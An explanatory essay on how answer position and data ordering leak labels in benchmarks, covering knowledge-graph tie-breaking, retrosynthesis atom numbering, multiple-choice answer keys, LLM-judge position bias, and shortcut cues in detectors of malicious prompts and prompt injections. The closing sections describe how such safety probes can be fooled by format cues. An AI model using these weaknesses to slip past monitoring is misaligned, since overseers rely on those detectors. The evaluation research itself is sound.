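A benchmark can reveal the correct answer to a model through its position in a list, or can use that position in scoring and raise the model's score. In tests of knowledge-graph completion, some scoring code put the correct answer first and then broke ties in its favour. In retrosynthesis, a chemistry task, the order of a molecule's atoms showed where the reaction had taken place.

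### Ranking thousands of candidate facts

A knowledge graph stores facts as two entities and a relation between them, such as *Barack Obama, parent, Natasha Obama*. These graphs have large gaps. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that over 70% of the people in Freebase, a widely used graph, have no recorded place of birth. Knowledge-graph completion is the task of filling such gaps. To test a model, researchers hide one entity in a known fact and have the model score every entity in the graph as a candidate for the empty place. The hidden entity is the label, and researchers judge the model by how high it ranks that entity.

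Some questions have several right answers. Malia Obama would also complete the example above, so researchers usually remove the other known answers from the list before they calculate the rank.

The most common summary of the results is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR):

MRR = (1/*n*) Σ 1/*r*ᵢ

where *n* is the number of questions and *r*ᵢ is the rank of the correct entity on question *i*. If a model ranks the correct entity first, second and tenth on three questions, its MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.53. A perfect model scores 1. The top places matter most, since moving from second to first adds 0.5 to a question's score and moving from 100th to 50th adds only 0.01.

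Rossi and colleagues define the correct candidate's rank as one plus the number of candidates with a higher score. Read literally, this formula leaves the rank unchanged when a wrong candidate has the same score as the correct one. They therefore say that researchers must also choose a rule for ties.

### A perfect score for a model that knows nothing

Sun, Vashishth and colleagues (2019), in *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, found that the evaluations of three neural networks, ConvKB, CapsE and KBAT, put the correct candidate first in the list and then sorted the list by score. The sort left tied candidates in their existing order, as may have happened with the TalkingData clicks, so the correct candidate ranked above every wrong one with the same score. A programmer could accidentally cause this by starting the list with the test fact and then appending the alternatives.

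A model that gives every candidate the same score would get perfect results under this rule. Clouatre, Trempe and colleagues (2020) point out in *MLMLM* that a model could do this by assigning every entity a likelihood of zero, since the tiebreaker would rank the correct entity first.

Suppose there are five candidates, A to E, and C is correct. One model gives A a score of 0.9, gives B, C and D 0.4 each, and gives E 0.1, so C could be second, third or fourth. A constant model gives all five the same score. The result depends on the tie rule:

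| Tie rule | Rank of C, three-way tie | Reciprocal rank | Rank of C, constant model | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct candidate first | 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct candidate last | 4 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Random place | 2, 3 or 4 | 0.36 on average | 1 to 5 | 0.46 on average |
| Average rank | 3 | 0.33 | 3 | 0.33 |

The 0.46 is the MRR expected from guessing among five candidates. With the 14,541 entities of FB15k-237, a standard test set drawn from Freebase, guessing would score about 0.0007, but the constant model would still score 1 under the first rule.

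Sun and colleagues recommend random placement. They consider the last-place rule unfair to models that produce ties, and argue that anyone choosing between equally good candidates in practice would have to pick one at random. Rossi and colleagues expect random placement and the average rank to agree on large test sets. The last two rows show that they agree on the mean rank but not on the MRR, because placing the right answer first raises the MRR more than placing it last lowers it. A paper should therefore name its tie rule even if the rule is fair.

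Rossi and colleagues also describe a rule that orders tied entities by their internal identifiers. They expect it to behave like random placement because the identifiers are independent of the scores, but the rule is safe only if the identifiers are also independent of the answers. For example, if the software numbered entities in order of first appearance, common entities, which are more often the right answer, would tend to have low numbers.

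### Where the ties came from

ConvKB and CapsE gave many candidates exactly the same score, which should be rare when a model calculates scores to many decimal places. The ties came from ReLU, a standard step that replaces negative numbers with zero. When Sun and colleagues ran correct facts from FB15k-237 through the networks, ReLU zeroed 87.3% of the values in ConvKB and 92.2% in CapsE, compared with 41.1% in an older network, ConvE. This left few nonzero values to distinguish one candidate from another.

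In one extreme example, ConvKB gave 8,520 of 14,541 wrong candidates the same score as the correct one. If no candidate had scored higher, the correct one's reciprocal rank would have been 1 if it was placed first among the tied candidates, but about 0.001 on average if it was placed randomly among them. Across the test set, the correct candidate tied with an average of 125 others in ConvKB, 197 in CapsE and 0.002 in ConvE.

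Sun and colleagues ran the models again with the correct candidate in different places. These are the MRRs on FB15k-237, with RotatE as an example of a model that produces few ties:

| Model | Published | Correct first | Random place | Correct last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotatE | 0.338 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| ConvKB | 0.396 | 0.407 | 0.243 | 0.130 |
| CapsE | 0.523 | 0.511 | 0.150 | 0.134 |

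ConvKB and CapsE were well ahead of RotatE in the published results. When the right answer was placed at random, both fell behind RotatE, and CapsE went from best to worst of the three. The results with random placement hardly varied over five runs, so luck in breaking ties does not explain the change.

The networks never saw the order of the list, so only their scores needed correcting. But the corrected scores may be slightly too low, because Sun and colleagues used the settings that the original teams had published. If those teams chose their settings using scores from the same lenient code, they would have favoured versions that produced ties. Either design might do better with settings chosen under a fair rule.

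In the published results, ConvKB's MRR was 21.8% higher than ConvE's on FB15k-237 but 42.3% lower on WN18RR, a test set of relations between words. RotatE beat ConvE on both. ConvKB's uneven performance prompted Sun and colleagues to examine the scores, although such unevenness does not prove a leak, since a method may suit one kind of data better.

The choice of measure can also hide the problem. On WN18RR, moving from first to random placement lowered ConvKB's MRR only from 0.251 to 0.249 but doubled the mean rank of the correct entity from 1,696 to 3,433. Most of the change in rank must have occurred far down the list, where it barely affects the reciprocal rank.

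### KBAT's separate error

KBAT's score fell even further than ConvKB's, from a published 0.518 to 0.157, because of a leak rather than ties. Its code had let test facts into negative sampling, the step that creates false facts for the model to learn from. Sun and colleagues do not describe the mechanism, but the code may have avoided using test facts as false examples, which would have let the model learn which facts were never marked as false.

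After they fixed this error, KBAT scored 0.157 wherever they put the correct candidate. This is surprising because KBAT's last layer is a version of ConvKB, and KBAT's original evaluation used the same lenient placement. Since placement made no difference, the drop in score measures the effect of the test facts and is not evidence about tie-breaking. A fair tie rule alone would not have revealed this leak.

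Sun and colleagues could not re-evaluate a fourth model, TransGate, because they found no public code. TransGate's published MRR on FB15k-237 was 0.404, which is 24.3% above ConvE's, but its result on WN18RR was 4.9% below ConvE's. ConvKB's results showed the same uneven pattern.

Clouatre and colleagues adopted random tie-breaking soon afterwards and compared their model only with results that used a similar rule. FB15k-237 is still in use. *GLIDR* (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025) used it to test a method that learns logical rules. The tie rule deserves particular attention with such methods, because a strict logical rule either fits a candidate or does not, and all the candidates it fits may get the same score.

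### Atom numbers that point to the reaction

Retrosynthesis works backwards from a molecule a chemist wants to make, called the product, to the ingredients that would react to form it, called the reactants. The usual test for a single step is USPTO-50K, a set of about 50,000 reactions from US patents. A model's top-1 accuracy is the share of test products for which its first suggestion exactly matches the recorded reactants.

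Most reactions change only a small part of the molecule, called the reaction center. Locating it is much of the problem, and the data in USPTO-50K could leak that location.

Each reaction in the dataset comes with an atom mapping, which gives each atom in the product the same number as the atom it came from in the reactants. Chemists use the numbers to see which bonds changed. Assigning them requires knowing both the reactants and the product, but in real use a model has only the product. The numbers therefore carry information from the answer.

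*Learning Graph Models for Retrosynthesis Prediction* (2020), which introduced the GraphRetro model, reported that the product atom numbered 1 was part of the change in about 75% of reactions. If two of a product's 25 atoms were part of the change, an atom picked at random would be one of them only 8% of the time.

Deleting the numbers may not be enough, because they can also affect the order in which the software writes the atoms. Chemists often store molecules as SMILES strings, which list the atoms one after another, and the same molecule has many valid strings. The string BrCCSc1cccs1 starts with a bromine atom (Br), but the reaction that forms this product joins the sulphur atom (S) in the middle to the carbon (C) before it. If the sulphur had number 1 and the software started there, the string could be S(CCBr)c1cccs1, which describes the same molecule but starts at the reaction center.

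If this happens often, a model can learn that the atoms listed first are likely to take part in the reaction. Deleting the numbers doesn't prevent this, because the atoms stay in the same order.

Software can write each molecule as one standard string, called the canonical form, but this string can still leak the reaction center if the software produces it while the atom numbers are attached. Maziarz, Tripp and colleagues (2023) explain in *Re-evaluating Retrosynthesis Algorithms with Syntheseus* that RDKit, the usual program, takes those numbers into account when it chooses the order of the atoms.

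### RetroXpert before and after the correction

*RetroXpert* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2020) reported top-1 accuracies of 70.4% when the model knew the reaction type and 65.5% when it did not (65.6% in the results table). The best earlier figures it cited were 63.2% and 52.6%, from the GLN model. Yan, Ding and colleagues wrote that all their reactions were in canonical form and that their method "does not take advantage of the data bias".

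They later reported that the leak had affected their results. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the project with a note about an information leak, and the default version of its code has the name "canonical_product". The GraphRetro paper took RetroXpert's corrected figures from the team's website:

| | Published | Corrected | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction type known, top-1 | 70.4% | 62.1% | −8.3 |
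| Reaction type known, top-10 | 86.8% | 80.9% | −5.9 |
| Reaction type unknown, top-1 | 65.6% | 50.4% | −15.2 |
| Reaction type unknown, top-10 | 83.3% | 63.4% | −19.9 |

Top-10 accuracy counts a product as solved if the recorded reactants are among the model's first ten suggestions. On top-1 accuracy, the correction turned RetroXpert's large lead over GLN into a small deficit. The drop was larger when the reaction type was unknown. This makes sense because the type helps locate the reaction center, so a model without it gains more from a leak.

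RetroXpert's original results contain another sign of a leak. The model uses one graph network to predict which bonds to break and a second network to turn the fragments into reactants. Without the reaction type, the first step was right for 64.9% of products. Given the correct fragments, the second step was right for 70.9%. If the second step had always failed after a mistake in the first and otherwise succeeded 70.9% of the time, overall accuracy would have been about 0.649 × 0.709 = 46%. The model's actual overall accuracy was 65.6%, which is higher than the accuracy of the first step alone.

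Yan and colleagues credited such recoveries to their training method, in which the second network was also trained on fragments that the first had got wrong. This may have helped, but the second network also received the product as a string. If the order of that string revealed the reaction center, the network could find it even when the fragments were wrong. The same calculation gives 63% when the reaction type is known. The corrected accuracies, 50.4% with the type unknown and 62.1% with it known, are much closer to the calculated 46% and 63% than the published ones were. This is only a rough check, because the two steps' errors are not independent and their separate scores come from the original data.

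Graph networks can avoid the problem by treating a molecule as a set of connected atoms and ignoring the order in which the file lists them. But according to the GraphRetro paper, a model can still exploit the leak if any of its operations depend on an atom's or a bond's position in the list. Gao, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *SemiRetro*, suspected that another graph-based model, G2G, might also have received leaked atom order. G2G had found the reaction center on its first guess for 75.8% of products when the reaction type was unknown, compared with 70.8% for GraphRetro and 69.3% for SemiRetro. They measured their own progress on this step against GraphRetro instead of G2G, but did not test whether G2G had used the order.

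### Removing the numbers, then reordering the atoms

Maziarz and colleagues recommend removing the atom numbers from the product before putting it into canonical form again. The order of the atoms then depends only on the product's structure, which the model is allowed to use. If the software chooses the order first, that order still reflects the numbers after they are deleted.

Developers still need the atom mapping to create training labels, such as which bonds broke. The GraphRetro team kept it by renumbering both sides of each reaction:

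1. They removed the numbers from the product and converted it to canonical form.
2. They numbered its atoms in the new order.
3. They matched the old product to the new one to find each atom's old and new number.
4. They gave the corresponding atoms in the reactants the new numbers.

As a check, they compared how many changes their software could extract from the reactions before and after renumbering the atoms. The new numbers still link each product atom to its source, but they no longer help identify the reaction center.

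Randomizing the order also breaks the link, much like shuffling the options in a multiple-choice test. In *Hierarchical Framework for Retrosynthesis Prediction with Enhanced Reaction Center Localization*, Yun and Lee (2024) numbered the atoms randomly and converted all the strings to canonical form.

### Atom order in papers from 2025 and 2026

Putting the reacting atoms first is legitimate if a model has to predict which ones they are. In *Order Matters in Retrosynthesis*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) deliberately start the list of atoms at the reaction center. In training, they use the atom mapping to find the true center. At test time, a separate network predicts the center from the product alone, and its top predictions determine the order.

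They also report what happens when the model receives the true center in the test:

| Dataset | Predicted center | True center |
|---|---|---|
| USPTO-50K | 61.2% | 71.1% |
| USPTO-Full, a larger collection | 51.3% | 63.4% |

Giving the model the true center raises its score by 10 to 12 points here. A hidden leak might add a similar amount, depending on the model and on how reliably the order revealed the center. Wang and colleagues reasonably describe the results with true centers as upper bounds, but they also say that these results surpass models trained on 10 billion reactions. That comparison is unfair because their model received part of the answer. Only the results with predicted centers show how well the model would work in use.

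Putting the reaction center first also helped the model learn. With this ordering, a version with 280,000 parameters performed as well as a version with 65 million parameters without it. An accidental leak could produce the same pattern, so a small model's surprisingly good performance is a reason to check the order of its inputs.

Some work with language models puts atom numbers back in the input. *Atom-anchored LLMs speak Chemistry* (2025) gives a model the product as a numbered SMILES string so that it can refer to particular atoms as it reasons. This is safe if the numbers come from the product alone, for instance from its canonical order, but numbers copied from a reaction dataset could bring back the most direct form of the leak.

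Atom numbers can also hide contamination. USPTO-50K comes from the same patents as USPTO-Full, so the training data in USPTO-Full may include test reactions from USPTO-50K. A simple text search can miss these copies because they may have different atom numbers or list their reactants in a different order. *ConRetroBert* (2026) describes removing the numbers, converting the molecules to canonical form and sorting the reactants before comparing the two sets. Removing the matches eliminated 5,722 of 699,134 training reactions, or 0.8%. This procedure finds duplicates, but the strings given to a model may still contain the order leak.

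Maziarz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that many practitioners already knew about the atom-number leak, and the work of Yun and Lee and of Wang and colleagues is consistent with this. But a few careful papers cannot show how common the repaired procedure is. The word "canonical" in a methods section doesn't show that a paper used it, since RetroXpert's paper also contained the word. Readers need to know whether the researchers removed the atom numbers before or after choosing the atom order.

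## Multiple-choice tests and the position of the right answer

The position of the options in a multiple-choice test can matter for two separate reasons. The test may have an unbalanced answer key, which puts the correct option in some positions more often than in others. The model may also have a position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of where it appears, regardless of the key. People often confuse these two faults because reordering the options reveals both.

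A model that always picks the first option scores 40% if the key puts 40% of the answers there, and 25% if a four-option key is balanced. More generally, let *k*ᵢ be the share of correct answers in position *i*, and *g*ᵢ the share of the model's guesses that go to that position. A model that knows nothing has an expected score of

Σ *g*ᵢ*k*ᵢ

The sum is 1/4 whenever the key is balanced (every *k*ᵢ is 1/4) or the guesses are evenly spread. Guessing can therefore score above or below chance only when both are uneven.

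Real models know some of the answers. In this invented example, each model knows 60% of the answers in every position and guesses the rest. The unbalanced key puts 40% of answers first and 20% in each of the other places:

| How the model guesses | Score, unbalanced key | Score, balanced key |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first option | 76% | 70% |
| First option 40% of the time, the others 20% each | 71.2% | 70% |
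| All options equally often | 70% | 70% |
| Always the last option | 68% | 70% |

All four models have the same amount of knowledge, but the unbalanced answer key makes the scores in the top and bottom rows differ by 8 points. An unbalanced key can lower a score as well as raise it.

### Where test writers put the answer

The problem is older than language models. In *Guess where*, Attali and Bar-Hillel (2003) found that people who write a single question tend to put the correct answer in the middle, and people who guess tend to look for it there. Both groups prefer middle positions to the ends by up to 3 or 4 to 1. With four options and a ratio of 4 to 1, B and C would each be correct 40% of the time, and A and D 10% each. Someone who guessed in the same proportions would be right 34% of the time, compared with 25% for uniform guessing.

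In real exams this middle bias almost disappears, because test makers balance the key. Attali and Bar-Hillel say that test makers balance it too much, which can also leak information. If a 20-question test has exactly five correct answers in each of four positions, a candidate who knows this and is sure of 19 answers can work out the position of the last. The image classifiers that found the missing class in a balanced batch used the same kind of elimination. A language model might be able to do this if it gets the whole test in a single prompt, but not if it gets each question separately.

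Placing the correct answers at random avoids the problem but causes some imbalance. In a test of 100 four-option questions, any one position will usually hold between 17 and 33 of the correct answers.

Language models that write tests can also favour certain positions for the right answer. *LegalBench.PT* (2025), a test of Portuguese law, used GPT-4o to generate questions and found that the second option was correct far too often. Nearly all the questions had four options, so the second was one of the middle positions that human writers also favour. *LegalBench.PT* randomised the order of the options before testing any models. Otherwise, GPT-4o might have gained an unfair advantage if it also favoured the second option when answering.

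Eighteen questions needed special treatment because they had options such as "None of the above" or "Both options a) and b) are possible". The team left a question unchanged if an option referred to others by letter. If the last option was a version of "none" or "all of the above", they shuffled only the options before it.

### TruthfulQA's original order

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions written to elicit common misconceptions from models. In its main multiple-choice version, MC1, each question has one correct option and several incorrect ones. EvalScope's *TruthfulQA*, the documentation of an evaluation tool, includes a sample record with a question about the smallest country that is at least one square mile in area. The correct option, Nauru, is listed first, and the target is A.

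This order was harmless under the original scoring. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) explain in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the original code calculated how likely the model was to produce each answer and chose the most likely one. The model never saw the options side by side, so they had no positions. Later it became common to show a model all the options at once and ask it to pick one. The order in the file could then become the order in the prompt without any change to the data.

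If every record lists the correct option first and an evaluator keeps that order, a model that always answers A will score 100%. A weaker preference for A also raises the score. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions and picks A on half of the rest. It will score 80%, compared with 70% if it picks at random among four options on the rest, or 68% among five.

Whether the correct answer always appears in the same position depends on the evaluation software. EvalScope says that it shuffles the answer choices. Inspect Evals' *TruthfulQA*, the documentation of a test suite from the UK AI Security Institute, lists a setting, on by default, that shuffles "the dataset", which could mean the questions, the options or both. Shuffling only the questions would leave every correct answer in the same position. The sample prompt on the same page lists the correct answer, Nauru, first, but one prompt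 doesn't show whether the options are shuffled, since a random shuffle of four options would put the correct one first a quarter of the time.

Aleph Alpha's *Source code for eval_framework.tasks.benchmarks.truthfulqa* shuffles the questions but has no step that shuffles the answer options. Its standard version scores each answer separately, as the original code did. Another version labels the options A, B, C and so on in the prompt and asks for a letter. The options get their letters in dataset order, so unless another part of the framework reorders them, the position of the correct answer carries over into the prompt. Any worked examples in the prompt would come from the same dataset and could all have the answer A.

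Counting how often each letter is correct in the finished prompts takes seconds. It is a better check than reading the documentation, because it covers every step that could have changed the order of the options.

### TruthfulQA's wording

The best-known criticism of TruthfulQA concerns the wording of its options, which shuffling them cannot fix. TurnTrout (2025) points out in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that many questions have several wrong options with nearly the same meaning. In a question about the song "Puff the Magic Dragon", one option is that it is about smoking weed and another is that it is about smoking marijuana. Only one option can be correct, so a test-taker can rule out both without knowing the song.

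TurnTrout (the AI researcher Alex Turner) found that, in 256 of the questions, always choosing the odd one out would be right 73% of the time, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. Also eliminating options that imply others would raise this to 79.6% in theory, though TurnTrout acknowledges that this figure may be slightly too high because of a logical flaw in the elimination rule that Alex Cloud pointed out. A language model applying both rules reached 66.6% without seeing the questions.

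After reading a draft of this criticism, TruthfulQA's creators released a version with only two options per question, one correct and one incorrect. Where possible, they chose wrong options that resembled the right ones in format and length. This removes the odd-one-out trick, but evaluators still need to randomise the order of the options.

*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* argues that models had not exploited the old version much, because nearly all of them scored higher with two options than with the original set. This is weak evidence, since guessing is right half the time with two options and only about 22% of the time in the old version, MC1. A model that knows 60% of the answers should score 80% on the new version by guessing the rest. Even if odd-one-out reasoning raised its success on the other MC1 questions from 22% to 40%, it would score 76% on MC1. The models' scores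 on the two versions also correlate closely, but that would happen if stronger models were better at both knowing the facts and odd-one-out reasoning.

The two-option version still has wording cues. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, tested on the version's 790 answer pairs, picked the true answer 68.9% of the time without seeing the question. The classifier used six surface features, such as the number of words and whether an answer opened with a negation. Even perfectly balancing the key would not change this figure, because the c cues are in the text of the options.

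### Reordering the options for language models

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues drew wide attention to position effects in 2023 with *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They found that models favour particular options, mainly because of the letters that label them, such as A, rather than their position. Most tests list the letters in order, so a preference for A has the same effect as a preference for the first option.

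*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) reordered the options for Codex, an OpenAI model. On an easy set of science questions, accuracy barely changed, from 93.1% to 92.8%. On the first part of ANLI, a harder reasoning test with three options, accuracy rose from 33.2% to 38.2% with no worked example in the prompt and fell from 61.7% to 54.0% with one. A model that can answer most questions correctly guesses less often, so the order of the options can affect its score less.

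That experiment used a "strong shuffle", which always moves the correct answer to a new position. This is a demanding test when the correct answers are spread evenly across positions, but it would be misleading for a file that always lists the correct answer first. A model that always chose A would fall from 100% to 0%, whereas random placement would correctly give it a chance-level score.

*Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) randomised the order of the options in six medical datasets. DeepSeek V3's average accuracy went from 66.70% to 67.02%, and a weaker model's went from 47.11% to 47.75%. This suggests that the original answer positions neither helped nor hurt either model much overall. The models may still have had position bias, because many individual answers can change while the gains and losses nearly cancel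 out in the average.

*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) counted changed answers instead. It tested two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma 4 12B, on questions with 20 options. When a model judged each option separately, nearly all the probability usually went to a few of them, so the researchers treated three options as serious candidates. They then shuffled all the options, only the candidates, or only the rest:

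| Options that changed places | Answers changed, Qwen3-8B | Answers changed, Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 17.8% | 11.0% |
| Only the three candidates | 14.0% | 7.2% |
| Only the other options | 15.3% | 6.0% |

The last row is surprising because the candidates kept their places and letters, so a preference for a particular place or letter cannot explain why the model's choice between them changed. Rearranging the options it had practically ruled out was enough to change its answer. Both partial shuffles changed more answers when the model gave its top option a lower probability, but the two shuffles had similar effects even when that probability was at least 0.9.

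Balancing the answer key would not make these individual answers more stable, so *Consider, Then Choose* proposes a method called Runoff, which drops the unlikely options before the model makes its final comparison. The effect may differ in size for larger models or four-option questions, since 20 options can be rearranged in far more ways than four.

Memorisation can also make a score change when the options are reordered. A model that saw a published test during training may have learned the options in their original order, and may do worse when that order changes, even if the key is balanced. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024) used option order to look for such contamination in 35 open models on four benchmarks. It found a high risk for the Qwen family on several of the benchmarks.

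Accuracy can also drop because shuffling breaks some questions, such as those with an option that reads "both B and D are correct". Comparing accuracy by the position of the correct answer helps to separate the causes. A model biased towards A should do better whenever the right answer is in position A, whatever the order of the other options. A model that has memorised the test should do better when the options are in their published order, wherever the right answer is.

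### Asking each question in several orders

Option rotation means asking the same question several times with the options in different orders. Four options have 24 possible orders, but only four are needed to put every option in every position once. Each new order shifts the options one place, with the last option moving to the front.

Suppose that W is correct and X, Y and Z are wrong. The table follows three models through the four orders. One knows the answer, one always picks the first option, and one is torn between W and X and picks whichever it meets first:

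| Order of options | Knows the answer | Always picks the first | Torn between W and X |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, X, Y, Z | W | W | W |
| Z, W, X, Y | W | Z | W |
| Y, Z, W, X | W | Y | W |
| X, Y, Z, W | W | X | X |
| Average accuracy | 100% | 25% | 75% |
| Correct in all orders | Yes | No | No |

The 75% is too high. W comes before X in exactly half of the 24 possible orders, so the third model would score 50% under full rotation. The short version puts each option in each position equally often, but it doesn't balance which of two options comes first. If the model were unable to decide between W and Z instead, it would score only 25% on the same four orders. Adding the reverse of each order, for eight in total, corrects the imbalance for every pair.

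Testing a model on every possible order of the answer options takes a lot of computation. MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge in 57 subjects, has nearly 14,000 questions, so testing all 24 orders of its four options would take about 336,000 answers per model. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024) describes this as impractical and uses two random shuffles instead. Four orders would take about 56,000 answers, and eight would take about 112,000. A question with 20 options has more than two quintillion possible orders, and even moving the options round one place at a time would take 20 times as many answers as using a single order.

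One random shuffle of each question's options is enough if the only aim is to remove an imbalance from the answer key of a large test. With 14,000 four-option questions, a shuffle will normally put between 24% and 26% of the correct answers in each position. Rotating the options is worth the extra runs when the test is small or when someone wants to know which answers depend on the order.

Researchers can summarise rotated results by average accuracy, which is the share of all answers that are correct, or by all-orders-correct accuracy, which counts a question only if the model gets it right in every order. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test and makes a new random guess each time on the rest. Over four orders, its average accuracy will be 70%, but its all-orders-correct accuracy will be only about 60.2%, because four guesses have a 1 in 256 chance of all being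 right.

The stricter measure, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order, removes almost all the credit for guessing. But it also lowers the score for occasional slips, and this effect grows with the number of orders. If a model has an independent 95% chance of being right each time, it will get about 81% of questions right in all four orders and only 29% in all 24. Scores on this measure are therefore comparable only if they used the same set of orders.

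A model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly in every order of the options may still not know the answer. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) took questions that models had answered correctly in every order and turned each option into a true-or-false question. The models usually accepted the correct option (LLaMA 3 8B did so in 92% to 95% of cases), but they also frequently accepted wrong options as true. They may have consistently chosen the correct option because they found it better than the others, without recognising that the others were false.

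### Model judges and preference data

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two replies is better. This is a two-option test, but it often has no answer key, so developers can't check the balance by counting how often each letter is correct. They can still count how often each system's reply came first.

Suppose a judge compares systems X and Y on 100 prompts. It prefers X's reply on 40 and Y's on 30, whatever the order, and picks whichever comes first on the other 30:

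| Order of the replies | X wins | Y wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| X always first | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Y always first | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Both orders, averaged | 55 | 45 | 0 |
| Both orders, counting a win only if the verdicts agree | 40 | 30 | 30 |

The order alone can decide the winner here. The last row is the most informative because it also shows how often the judge's verdict depends on the order. Running both orders doubles the number of judge calls. Randomising the order for each prompt needs no extra calls and removes the advantage on average, but it doesn't show which verdicts would have changed if the order were reversed.

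Some preference tests have an answer key, and the correct answer can be in the same position every time. HHH Eval asks a model to choose the more helpful, honest or harmless of two replies. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) notes that the correct reply is "consistently A in the original dataset". A model that always answered A would therefore get a perfect score on that dataset.

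To correct for this, the team presented each pair in both orders and added up the probabilities that the model gave to each reply. Suppose the better reply gets 0.80 as A but only 0.15 as B. Its total is 0.95 and the worse reply's is 0.20 + 0.85 = 1.05, so the model fails the question, although it would have passed in the original order. If the better reply gets 0.70 as A and 0.40 as B, its total is 1.10 and the model passes.

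This works whenever the pull towards A is equally strong in both orders. Let *q* be the model's preference for the better reply and *b* its pull towards A, both in log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement. The better reply then has log-odds of *q* + *b* as A and *q* − *b* as B. If σ converts log-odds back into a probability, the better reply's total is

σ(*q* + *b*) + σ(*q* − *b*)

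which is greater than 1 exactly when *q* is positive. The pull towards A cannot change the verdict. With the original order alone, the model would pass whenever *q* + *b* was positive, so a large enough *b* could hide a preference for the worse reply.

Data like this would do more damage in training. A judge trained on pairs whose better reply always comes first can fit them perfectly by learning to answer A. It would also score 100% on held-out pairs from the same file, but if it had learned nothing else, randomising the order would reduce its score to 50%. Swapping a random half of the training pairs removes the cue. Developers can also train on both orders of every pair, but they must then keep both copies in the same split, either training or test. A model that scores each reply separately cannot learn this cue because it is not given the replies in any order, just as the order of TruthfulQA's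 options did not matter under its original scoring.

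## Prompt templates that differ by label

A prompt template is the fixed text around each question to a language model: the instructions, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's, any worked examples, and the spaces and line breaks between them. If the template varies with the label, a model can predict the label from the template without using the question.

Suppose a developer is training a classifier to separate 100 harmful requests, stored in one file, from 100 harmless ones, stored in another. Her script leaves a line break at the end of each harmful request but strips it from the harmless ones. A rule that checks only for the line break has an AUC of 1.0, and nobody would see the difference on a screen. If 90% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones end in a line break, the AUC is still 0.90, because the harmful request scores higher in 81% of harmful-harmless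 pairs and the two tie in 18%, with each tie counting as half. Stripping every trailing line break makes all the pairs tie and lowers the rule's AUC to 0.5.

*Escalate or Close* (2026) reports a case in a benchmark of attacks on websites. The benchmark's software sent every attack to the same address under the same parameter name. A control classifier given only the form of each request, such as its host, path and parameter names, separated attacks from ordinary traffic with an AUC of 1.000. After the researchers moved the attacks into requests with the same form as ordinary ones, its AUC fell to 0.496. The attacks still had the software's unusual encoding of punctuation. An encoded opening parenthesis appeared in 0.2% of ordinary requests but in at least 67% of the attacks in four families. Attack code probably contains more parentheses, so only part of that difference comes from the software's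 encoding.

The length of a text can leak the label too. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes an early dataset whose malicious examples were single sentences of about 20 words, while the harmless ones were documents of about 120 words. A classifier could label nearly every example correctly from length alone. The team then inserted each malicious sentence into the middle of a harmless document. This removes most of the cue, although the malicious documents should still be slightly longer on average.

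### Pooled sources and random splits

Developers often train detectors of malicious prompts on many public datasets at once. Many of these detectors are probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's hidden states (the numbers it computes while processing a text). A probe often reads only the hidden state at the last token, which in the invented dataset could be the line break.

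Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, pooled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Six contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so for those eleven, recognising the dataset was enough to know the label. A classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the model's internal features with 96.6% accuracy.

As with the 200-file archive, a random split between training and test data cannot reveal this problem. If the data comes from ten sources, each with its own template and only one label, a random split puts prompts from every source in both sets. A model can then get every test prompt right by memorising which label goes with each template. If the developer instead holds out one whole source, its template is new to the model, so the memorised labels don't help.

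Fomin compared the two methods on four language models. Cross-validation, which repeats the random split so that every prompt is tested once, gave much higher AUCs than holding out each dataset in turn:

| Language model | AUC, random splits | AUC, whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

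A new dataset also brings unfamiliar kinds of attack, so the drop does not measure leakage alone. When Fomin removed 14 internal features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, the AUC barely changed, so the paper does not claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. The gap was also large, at 12.5 percentage points, on five datasets that contain both labels, where recognising the source is not enough to identify the label. Part of the drop may also come from the scoring, because the held-out AUC combines scores from separately trained classifiers, which may not use the same scale.

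Holding out a source also fails to reveal any cue that all the sources share. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) give an example in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in a web page, email or file for an AI agent to read. In the standard test, a probe must distinguish moments when the agent has just read an injection from other moments in the same conversations. A control classifier given only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts scored 0.96 to 0.98. It still scored 0.91 to 0.96 on applications absent from the training data, such as a travel-booking service. The benchmark places its injections at predictable moments in every application, so testing on new applications did not remove the cue.

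### Giving both classes the same format

A more direct test keeps the format and changes the content. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that were at least 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training sources. They then had GPT-4o make the malicious prompts harmless while keeping their structure, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions of two datasets, the share rose to between 83% and 100%.

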